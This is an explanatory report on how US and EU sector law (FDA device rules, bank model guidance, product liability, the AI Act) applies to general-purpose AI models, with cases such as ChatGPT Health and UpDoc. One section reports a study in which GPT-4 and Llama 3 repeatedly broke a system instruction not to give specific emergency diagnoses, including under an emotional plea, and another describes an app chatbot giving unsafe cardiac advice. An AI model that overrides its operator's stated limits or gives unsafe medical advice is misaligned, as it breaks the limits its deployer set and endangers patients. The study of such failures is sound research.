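# Which rules written for narrow algorithms can bind general-purpose AI models

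## Narrow rules, general-purpose models and what it means to bind

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many different products. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the law that might govern their use is older than they are. Legislators, agencies and courts in the United States and the European Union developed their rules on medical devices, bank models, discrimination and defective products with software that had one known job, ordinary goods and decisions by people in mind. Whether device law applies depends on a product's "intended use". For bank supervision it depends on what counts as a "model", for employment law on who is an "employer" or its "agent", and for product liability on whether the thing that did harm was a "product".

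Governments use sector law to govern AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 legal and policy instruments, of which 25 govern a single field, such as finance, health or elections, rather than AI itself. Those 25 contain 97 of the 382 relevant provisions, about a quarter. They all come from ten of the jurisdictions, and the other ten use only AI-specific instruments. The count probably understates the role of older law, because it includes sectoral instruments only if they have provisions on AI, and ordinary liability statutes usually have none.

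### One job or many

A narrow algorithm does one stated job. In credit scoring, the standard example, a lender enters a fixed set of facts about a borrower (income, debts, payment history) and gets back a number that estimates the chance of default. Developers usually build such software by supervised learning, which means they show it many past cases with the right answers and adjust it until it reproduces those answers.

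This design helps regulators, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. To test the score, an evaluator runs the software on past loans that the developer kept out of the training data and compares the predictions with what the borrowers actually did. The software has one job, so it is clear what to measure. The evaluator also knows what kinds of input to expect, and a second evaluator using the same data and metric should get the same result. Many of the audits and impact assessments that lawmakers have required of AI rely on all of these conditions.

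Makers of general-purpose models instead train them on a huge body of text to predict missing or following words, without specifying any other task. This method is called self-supervision because the text supplies its own answers. To predict well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, and it uses that same representation to draft a contract, debug code or write a children's story. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in all sectors, defines these models partly by that breadth. Its original text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, says a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however it comes to market. The Act's *Recital 97* calls for a clear distinction between the model and the AI system. Roughly, the model is the trained component and the system is the working application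 around it, such as a chatbot with its interface, standing instructions and filters.

Testing general-purpose models is much harder. With no single task to measure, evaluators test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues think those scores are often only weakly linked to performance on a real job. The inputs also have no natural limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its 2024 briefing paper for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, describes a chatbot that takes a free-text account of laboratory values, vital signs and medical history and returns a list of possible diagnoses. Its makers may never have seen that combination of facts. The same input can also produce different answers at different times. Older machine-learning tools could be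 opaque too, but the FDA regards them as generally reproducible, so testers could usually repeat a result even when they couldn't explain it.

Developers also revise their models often, and a company that sells a product built on one may have no say in when they do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions this as a concern for device makers.

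The line between narrow tools and general-purpose models is blurry. Wang and colleagues would not treat a general-purpose model as a narrow tool even if a bank used it to answer only one question. Even after fine-tuning (further training for a particular job), the model keeps its general representation, and the people who built it need not know anything about the job. Confining the model to one use does make testing easier, because the bank can check that use against known outcomes. It does much less to address the other difficulty, which is that several companies contributed to the result.

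### Who is in the supply chain

The developer trains the model and offers it to others. Another company may build a product on it, such as a hiring tool or a symptom checker. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital, bank or employer, that puts the model or product to a particular use. The user types the question and reads the answer. Sometimes the person who bears the consequences never uses the software. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call that person the recipient in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

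Sources name these roles differently, which causes confusion. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model. The AI Act uses it for the organisation at the end that uses the system under its own authority, and calls the companies further up the chain "providers". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act's scheme as distinguishing providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, with each company's duties depending on its role.

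In practice the chain is closer to a web. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model providers and uses more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. That number falls to about 4,500 without organisations that appear fewer than three times, and the data don't include private deals. One company often has several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot.

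Older rules assume an arrangement that was common with narrow tools, in which the developer and deployer worked together and both knew from the start what the tool was for. Reed and colleagues find that British and EU rules share the assumption that the regulated party can foresee the risks of its activity, control them and explain what went wrong. In a supply chain built on a general-purpose model, the knowledge this requires is scattered. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but cannot know every use. The company that adapts the model shapes its use but often has less technical skill. The bank or hospital at the end of the chain knows its own business best but may not know about weaknesses that a supplier has already found. Suppliers may keep such findings secret for commercial reasons, or may not have noticed the risk themselves. Some risks arise only when two companies' components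 are combined.

The assumption of a known purpose appears in the texts themselves. US bank supervisors advise that developing a model generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. The AI Act defines the "performance" of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under that definition, a model with no specific purpose has no performance to measure until someone builds a system on it.

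Law has coped with long supply chains before. American product liability law can hold every seller in the chain liable and leave them to settle who pays, and the AI Act can turn a deployer that changes a system's purpose into a provider. Wang and colleagues see a new difficulty in separating each company's contribution. Once a second company has fine-tuned a model and built it into an application, a court will struggle to say whose work produced a given answer. They don't think this should free developers from responsibility, because developers are few and keep control of the core components. When a developer offers its own chatbot directly to the public, one company still controls both the design and the terms of use.

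### Coverage, reach and force

Whether a rule "applies to AI" is better treated as three questions, though lawyers and companies often speak of it as one. *Coverage* is whether a given use of the model meets the rule's legal definition. *Reach* is whether the duty falls on the developer or only on someone further down the supply chain. *Force* is whether anybody can enforce the duty, who that is, and whether there is a workable way to show compliance. A duty to prove something that nobody knows how to prove will either keep a product off the market or turn into paperwork.

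A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank supervisors, is an example. If a bank buys an ordinary statistical credit score from a vendor, the guidance covers the score, because its principles extend to models from outside suppliers. It does not reach the vendor, because its advice is for banks, and it acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology behind its product. It also has little force. The supervisors say it sets no enforceable standard and promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. If the bank replaces the score with a generative model, the guidance fails the coverage test too, because a footnote excludes generative AI.

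The distinction matters in practice because each problem has a different fix. A gap in coverage needs a new definition, and a gap in reach needs a duty on a different company. Neither fix would help much where no agency has the power, or the test method, to enforce what the law already requires.

### Laws, guidance and lawsuits

A rule's legal force depends largely on the type of document that contains it. Statutes passed by a legislature are binding. In the United States, an agency can also make binding regulations if Congress has delegated the power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes the final rule, generally at least 30 days before it takes effect. In the EU, "regulation" has a different meaning. It is a law, such as the AI Act, that applies directly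 in every member state, while a directive, such as the new Product Liability Directive, requires member states to write its contents into national law.

Guidance is weaker because it generally binds no one. An agency uses guidance to explain how it reads the law or how it plans to use its discretion, and can issue and withdraw it quickly, with less public involvement. The FDIC (2021), the US deposit insurer and one of the supervisors behind the bank guidance, adopted a rule confirming that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law.

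Companies may feel pressure to follow their regulator's guidance even when it isn't legally binding. According to the law firm Davis Polk, bank examiners long treated the 2011 model guidance as though it were law, and the disclaimer in the 2026 version deliberately breaks with that practice. Courts have also looked past such disclaimers. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the federal appeals court in Washington agreed to review environmental guidance, despite its standard statement that it was not binding, because the guidance required state authorities to change the terms of companies' permits.

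Some official documents are not even guidance, though headlines may call them new AI rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from August 2026, is a discussion paper. The agency presents it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its existing legal powers would allow the approaches it discusses.

Courts also make law. In the American and English traditions, judges have developed much of the law on carelessness and defective goods case by case, as injured people sued. Such law can apply to AI without mentioning it, which is a great advantage here. But it develops slowly and only on the facts that litigants bring, and it usually limits liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen.

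A lawsuit comes after the harm, whereas a duty to test a device or validate a bank model applies before release or first use. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the company know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) adds that using both is generally better. Neither alone brings risk down to the right level, since regulators know too little and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay.

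For general-purpose models, these criteria support both checks before release and remedies after harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for more attention to remedies because some harms emerge only in real use and no check before release can reliably anticipate them. That is a serious point about a model with open-ended inputs. But liability works only if victims sue, and an applicant whom a model ranked 200th out of 300 may never learn that they had grounds to sue.

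### Four uses of one model

Suppose that one developer's model ends up in four places.

Suppose a person with chest pain describes it to a chatbot and asks whether to go to hospital. The developer that trained the model also runs the chatbot, so no doctor, clinic or device company is involved. The chatbot may also answer questions about tax or cooking.

A bank uses the same model to draft credit decisions. Its software passes an applicant's file to the model, which proposes a decision and writes out the reasons. A loan officer then approves or changes the draft. The developer may not know that the bank does this, and the applicant deals only with the bank.

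An employer ranks job applicants with a hiring tool that a software company has built on a general-purpose model. The model's developer built the system that processes the CVs, the software company wrote its instructions for what counts as a good candidate, and the employer supplied the job description. If the ranking favours one group over another, any of the three may have contributed.

A teenager talks to a general-purpose model for months, at first about homework and later, most evenings, about being lonely. No bank, employer or hospital is involved, and perhaps no adult knows. Any harm may come from the conversations as a whole, without any single answer that a tester would have marked as wrong.

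## Intended use: when a chatbot counts as a medical device

When someone with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, US device law applies only if the chatbot is a "device". The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main federal statute, defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including a component or accessory, that is "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. The definition also covers articles whose makers intend them to affect the structure or any function of the body. Software can qualify without hardware.

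Software is a medical device if its maker intended it for diagnosis, regardless of how accurate or dangerous it is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), device makers have general duties such as registering with the FDA, running a quality system and reporting adverse events, and most AI devices so far have also needed FDA review before sale. The FDA has no authority over software functions that fall outside the definition of a device.

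### How the FDA works out what a maker intended

*Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the regulation at 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the persons legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company and its representatives write or say, from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances of its distribution, so the company's own account of its intentions is not decisive. One such circumstance is that people use the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises.

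When the FDA revised the regulation, it rejected some commenters' argument that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (Federal Register, 2021) explains that a company could otherwise escape the law by leaving out its claims or making false ones. The notice describes a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts, labeled as not for human consumption. The sellers knew that customers took them as drugs. The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information, and the jury convicted. In another case, a manufacturer of surgical gloves denied intending them for medical procedures. The court held that the gloves were devices because the only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use.

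In a tobacco case in 2000, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether intent can exist without claims, though four dissenting justices endorsed the FDA's view that it can. The broad reading therefore rests on the regulation and on lower courts, which have mostly accepted it.

### The software that Congress took out

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the device definition. They include software for running a health facility, for keeping patient records, and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle in ways unrelated to disease. The exclusion that matters most for language models is the one for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do about a patient. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, a software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

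1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
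4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Each criterion again depends on intent. Together they describe a product that gives ordinary clinical information to a trained person who can check it. For example, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device.

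This exclusion does not cover software for patients. In the same document, the FDA says that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The same paragraph about chest pain could therefore fall outside device law when a doctor reads it but within it when a patient does. The reader matters because the exclusion depends on the reader's ability to spot a mistake.

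### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on decision support on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The main change concerns software that gives a doctor one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list. Under the 2022 version, such software was a device. That is still the FDA's formal view, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

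The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* called the change "a bit confusing", since the old rule remains in place alongside the new leniency. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), by the law firm Polsinelli in the National Law Review, notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an answer was the only appropriate one. Nobody could settle that in advance for a language model that can answer thousands of different clinical questions.

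The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions, though the result for emergency software is much the same. In 2022 it treated urgency as a reason to find that software did more than support a professional. Now it mainly cites the requirement of independent review, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis of a recommendation and that people rely more heavily on automated advice under pressure.

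A third change may help makers of language models more than the first two. The FDA used to recommend that companies describe the software's logic or methods to users. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, which need not include the logic or methods.

The other document of January 6, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), concerns low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes products excluded by law from those the FDA chooses not to regulate. Congress excluded software from the device definition if it is solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to disease. The law may cover other wellness products, but the FDA has decided not to enforce it against them and can reverse that decision without Congress. The same is true of products under the single-answer policy for doctors.

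The revision mainly benefits wearables. The FDA had regarded measuring blood pressure as inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Now a wristband that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product if the company has validated the readings and offers them only for wellness. At a town hall on the policy, FDA officials said such a product may tell users that their resting heart rate has been high and that they should check with a doctor if this is unexpected. But it should not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A chatbot that tells a user with chest pain that it might be angina goes well past that limit.

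### The developer's argument

The law defines a medical device by its maker's intended use. A developer that states it does not intend its general-purpose model for medical use can therefore argue that the model is not a device and that medical device rules do not apply to it.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, it wrote that the product supports medical care without replacing it and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that the disclaimer fails and that the FDA should act.

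The premise about the law is correct if "intended" carries its legal meaning, and the developer did write the disclaimer. But the conclusion follows only if a maker's statement settles the maker's intent, and courts have rejected that assumption many times. In 1985 a federal appeals court considered imitation cocaine sold as incense "not for drug use" and wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent".

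This refutes the argument, but someone still has to show that the developer intended a medical use. The evidence for that varies considerably between products.

Marketing is the most familiar kind of evidence of intended use. The FDA considers even a product's name relevant if it implies use on a particular part of the body, and gives the invented example "CardioCalm". The name "ChatGPT Health" is vaguer, but OpenAI also promoted the product for understanding test results and preparing for appointments. If a developer advertises a general chatbot for writing and coding, its marketing may contain little evidence of an intended medical use.

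A product's design can also be evidence of its intended use. The FDA's example is a stent whose size suits a use other than the one its maker declares. Martin and Peile extend the idea to omissions, arguing that if ChatGPT Health has no guardrails to stop people from seeking a diagnosis, their absence is a feature of its design. That seems too broad, because a search engine has no such guardrails either. Features that a company builds specifically for health are better evidence. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records, which is hard to explain unless OpenAI expects users to ask about their own health. The law firm also describes HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of how well models handle realistic clinical conversations.

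A test like that is evidence that the developer worked on medical answers. But a responsible company would want its model to handle such questions safely even if it wished nobody asked them, and the law should not punish it for checking. Similarly, if a drug company sends doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat the warnings as evidence that the company intended that use.

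More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to an OpenAI figure reported in HMP Global's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health*. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) lists a product's "well-known uses and abuses" among the kinds of evidence that can show intent, along with internal company documents. OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't know about this use, because it announced the figure itself.

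The regulation gives only narrow protection to companies that know their devices are put to other uses. A firm does not acquire a new intended use "based solely on" knowing that health care providers prescribe or use its device that way. This protection covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, and it doesn't mention use by patients. A developer that has never sought authorisation for its chatbot therefore can't rely on it, and the wording leaves room for the FDA to argue that knowledge alone is enough to establish a new intended use.

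The FDA's examples make that argument look weaker. Several involve products with legitimate non-medical uses, such as nitrous oxide, which is used in food, and industrial silicone. In each case, the seller was supplying the product for a medical or drug use. One group sold balloons of the gas outside a rock concert, and a clinic operator injected the silicone into clients. Nobody suggested that knowing about such clinics put every silicone maker in the medical business, and the developer of a general chatbot is more like a silicone maker than a clinic operator.

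According to the FDA, a product's physical effect also matters. Claims count most for a product such as honey, which becomes a drug when a seller advertises it as a cure. A substance with a real effect on the body can be a drug even if the seller claims nothing. Software that only produces text has no chemical effect, which favours the developer, but it may well be able to diagnose, which honey can't. The cases on substances don't resolve this. Known mass use therefore looks like good supporting evidence but a weak case by itself. It becomes a strong case when combined with a health-related name and a connection to medical records.

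### Can an instruction keep a model outside the definition?

A developer might not only disclaim medical use but also tell the model to stay within the limits. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested how well that works with the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that it had no FDA authorisation, and that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. In particular, they warned it against giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive for a severe acute illness.

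The researchers then asked for preventive advice about an imaginary patient, and after that described an emergency. The five emergencies, one for each medical setting, were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do and pleaded with the model. They ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

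On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the rules, although Llama 3 began a device-like answer four times before replacing it with a refusal. When given a plain description of an emergency, GPT-4 broke the rules in all of its answers and Llama 3 in 52%, by giving device-like advice such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. The intern's plea, which was meant to be the harder test, produced fewer violations, at 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3.

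Many of these violations were good advice. A bystander at an overdose should call an ambulance and give naloxone, and withholding that advice to preserve a model's regulatory status would be worse. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own table, where Llama 3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats.

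The experiment was small and models have improved greatly since, so the percentages do not show how often current products fail. Device-like output also does not make a product a device, because the legal test is intent. But the result matters for design. The FDA's 2021 notice mentions software functions that a company has built but locked. The agency may leave such a function out of its review, and the company needs any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. An instruction that a model fails to follow in half of all emergencies, or in every one, is a weak lock. A developer that knows its instruction fails would struggle to use it as proof of intent.

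### One question about chest pain, three products

In the first case, the person types the question into a general chatbot that carries a standard disclaimer and has no health branding or link to medical records. The FDA's sentence about recommendations to patients, read literally, would cover the answer, but it appears in guidance, which isn't binding and can't remove the statute's requirement of intent. The FDA could still bring a case, but it might well lose, since the outcome would depend on the uses the developer knew about and on what its internal documents showed about its plans for health.

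Now suppose the person asks a health-branded version that draws on their medical records, which show high cholesterol. The branding, design and known use all indicate a medical purpose, despite the disclaimer. The law applies function by function, so this does not make every feature a device function. Workout and diet advice can still fall under the healthy-lifestyle exclusion, but answering a question about chest pain can't, because it relates directly to diagnosing a disease.

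Even so, the FDA might not enforce its device rules against the chest-pain function. The FDA's *Step 7 Does Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications Guidance Apply* explains that the agency generally does not enforce them against software that helps patients manage their own conditions without suggesting specific treatment. Its June 2022 list of tolerated functions, on an archived U.S. government page, included software that turns a checklist of common signs and symptoms into a list of possible conditions. A chatbot does something similar if it offers a few possible causes and urges the user to seek care, but not if it also recommends a drug. The same product may do either, depending on how the user phrases the question.

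The hospital version is different because nobody disputes its purpose. Suppose a software company uses the model to build a tool that takes a patient's notes and test results and gives emergency doctors likely diagnoses. The only question is whether the tool qualifies for the decision-support exclusion, and two of the FDA's examples strongly suggest that it doesn't. Software that uses findings from ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack is a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test gets the new leniency, but not if it predicts events in the next 24 hours.

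Moving the tool from the emergency department to an outpatient clinic could therefore change how the FDA treats it. The main obstacle would then be the requirement for independent review. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) argues that language models cannot meet it, because the real basis of an answer is a long series of probability calculations that no doctor can inspect. Any explanation the model gives is only more output, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim.

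This reading is stricter than the FDA's. The agency asks for a plain-language account of the general approach, the data and the validation studies, with enough detail about the patient for a doctor to apply their own judgement. It also accepts other methods that achieve the same end. A tool that opens the relevant guideline beside each recommendation might pass. Its maker would still have trouble describing the data, because it did not train the underlying model and may not know what data was used.

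Device law would place these duties on the software company, because the regulation defines intended use by the intent of whoever is responsible for the labelling. A later seller that intends a new use must supply the labelling for it. The model's developer can fall outside device law if it offers only a general service. The statutory definition also covers components, but only those with a medical purpose.

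### Intended purpose in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the term "intended purpose" and ties it more closely than US law does to the manufacturer's own materials: the label, the instructions for use, promotional material and statements, and the clinical evaluation. That list does not include how customers are known to use the product. The maker of a general chatbot with a consistent disclaimer and no health marketing therefore has a better argument in Europe than in the United States that the chatbot is not a medical device.

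A chatbot that makes a clear medical claim still counts as a medical device if it carries a disclaimer. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined a blood-pressure app with an estimated five million downloads that included a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". When first opened, the app told users that it was no substitute for professional advice, then offered them a choice of specialists. When a tester described chest pain and nausea that got worse on the stairs, the "cardiologist" suggested possible angina, rest and an appointment. Physicians who assessed the answer said it should have advised immediate medical attention. Another tester reported chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, and the chatbot suggested jet lag, missing a possible clot in the lung. Freyer and colleagues conclude that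 the app is a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose. It had no approval in the EU or the US, and its maker was in Hong Kong. The case shows that applying device rules to a product achieves little when enforcement is weak. They think app stores have a legal duty to stop distributing such products.

The EU is stricter than the United States on professional tools. Freyer and colleagues mention possible exceptions for software aimed at health professionals, but only under US law. The outpatient version of the hospital tool could therefore fall outside US device law and still count as a device in the EU.

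Once a product is a device in the EU, its intended purpose also becomes the starting point for managing its risks. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, think that language models disrupt this process. In their example, a company offers a model that examines chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. One doctor uses it for that, but another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model does so, and in effect it now serves patients with any lung disease. Onitiu and colleagues say the prompt introduces a new intended use. Legally, it may be better to call this use outside the intended purpose, since a doctor's question can't change the manufacturer's documents. But manufacturers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and almost any medical question is foreseeable when users can type whatever they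 want.

### How regulators have treated the chatbots launched in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA issued its new guidance. Anthropic followed on January 11 with Claude for Healthcare, which also connects to users' medical records. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had already said that the agency would not pursue such products. In an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, he grouped ChatGPT with Google as a product that only supplies information. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, adding that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he set one condition, that companies must not claim something is medical grade.

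That is a test based on claims, which the FDA had expressly rejected in 2021. It is also hard to reconcile with the guidance of the same month, under which software that gives recommendations to patients is a device. A television interview does not change either document. Makary had left by July. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the acting commissioner told the public that month that some policies Makary had set out in medical journals were not official. Those articles concerned cell therapies and personalised medicines, not chatbots, but a new commissioner could drop the lenient position on chatbots just as easily. The FDA's August discussion paper on generative devices does not change the existing rules.

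A company that openly states a medical purpose has to prove its case to the FDA, while one that disclaims medicine can answer the same question for far more people without review. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing generative app from RecovryAI, which gives the company closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell the app. Martin and Peile describe ChatGPT Health, by contrast, as wholly unregulated.

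## Evidence of safety for a medical device that accepts any question

A company that accepts that its chatbot is a medical device usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The agency has long experience reviewing narrow software. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices that contain some AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a typical one marks suspicious spots on a scan. A chatbot is harder to review because nobody can list everything users will ask it.

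### How clearance works

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale, while the maker of a Class III device generally has to prove safety and effectiveness with clinical trials. Most AI devices have taken a route in between, the 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new safety questions. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category and usually requires more evidence.

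A maker must file a new submission for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. To avoid repeated submissions, the maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each must pass. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

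Every step assumes the device has a fixed function. The risk class depends on the harm a wrong answer could do, but the same chatbot may get one question about a rash and the next about a stroke. The comparison needs an earlier device with the same purpose, and no cleared device is meant to answer whatever a patient asks. A change plan has to describe the changes, which a company can't do if its supplier decides when and how to retrain the model.

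### What the FDA cleared in the UpDoc case

On December 23, 2025, after a 12-week review, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. Its maker, also called UpDoc, did not announce the clearance until June 2026 (UpDoc, 2026). The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company described the app as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

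The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc more modestly, as a drug dose calculator. Its predicate, the d-Nav System, is an earlier insulin dose calculator in the same category. That category oddly falls under a regulation on predicting lung function.

A doctor sets up the treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or by talking to the "UpDoc Agent". The software then calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, gives a default limit of 20% on each adjustment, so a dose of 20 units could rise to 24 at most. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover,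 the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm handles the dosing.

The FDA's entry under clinical studies is "Not applicable", and the company states in its summary that it did no clinical testing. The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity tests, plus studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, traces the product to a Stanford randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant, which ran from 2021 to 2022. Neither official summary cites that trial as evidence.

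This seems reasonable for the dosing rules, which are fixed, set by a doctor and similar to those in a calculator already on sale, but less so for the conversation. Innolitics points out that the main risk from the language model is that it fails to extract the right facts and pass them on, rather than that it invents a dose. Suppose a patient says their glucose is 118, within a typical target range of 80 to 130, and the software records 180. The rules might then correctly calculate a dose increase that the patient doesn't need. Neither summary gives an error rate for data that patients enter by voice or chat.

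The change plan also relies on fixed rules. It covers five kinds of change (the FDA's document gives the number as six but lists five), including new insulin products, new screen layouts and new ways to enter data. Every change must pass all of its tests and preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The list includes adding Spanish or Mandarin but not replacing the language model. Adding a language is a simple translation job for fixed text, but a language model's ability to understand patients in that language would need its own test.

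### Why the FDA says it has not authorised a generative AI device

In September 2026, nine months after the UpDoc clearance, the government spokesperson also told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. This seems to contradict the company, but the company is probably describing what its product contains, while the FDA is describing what it reviewed.

The FDA's decision summary does not mention AI or a language model. Innolitics notes that the public record doesn't identify a foundation model or version, though a trade publication reported in 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4. The function described in the record calculates doses by fixed rules and uses chat only for entering the data. The agency has not explained its count, but this is the most likely reason it left UpDoc out. If so, UpDoc is a precedent for putting a language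 model around a conventional device. No company has yet obtained authorisation for a device whose medical advice comes from a generative model.

In September 2026, UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, had chosen it to lead work on an autonomous clinical AI system, with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA taking part. An insulin calculator would be a poor predicate for such a system.

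Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work, until the agency clarifies what it wants.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026 is the agency's first detailed account of how it might review these devices. The paper is not binding, and the FDA says it does not set out the evidence the agency expects in future applications. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA followed a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. The comment period for the 2026 paper closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions. No draft guidance seems to have followed by early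 December.

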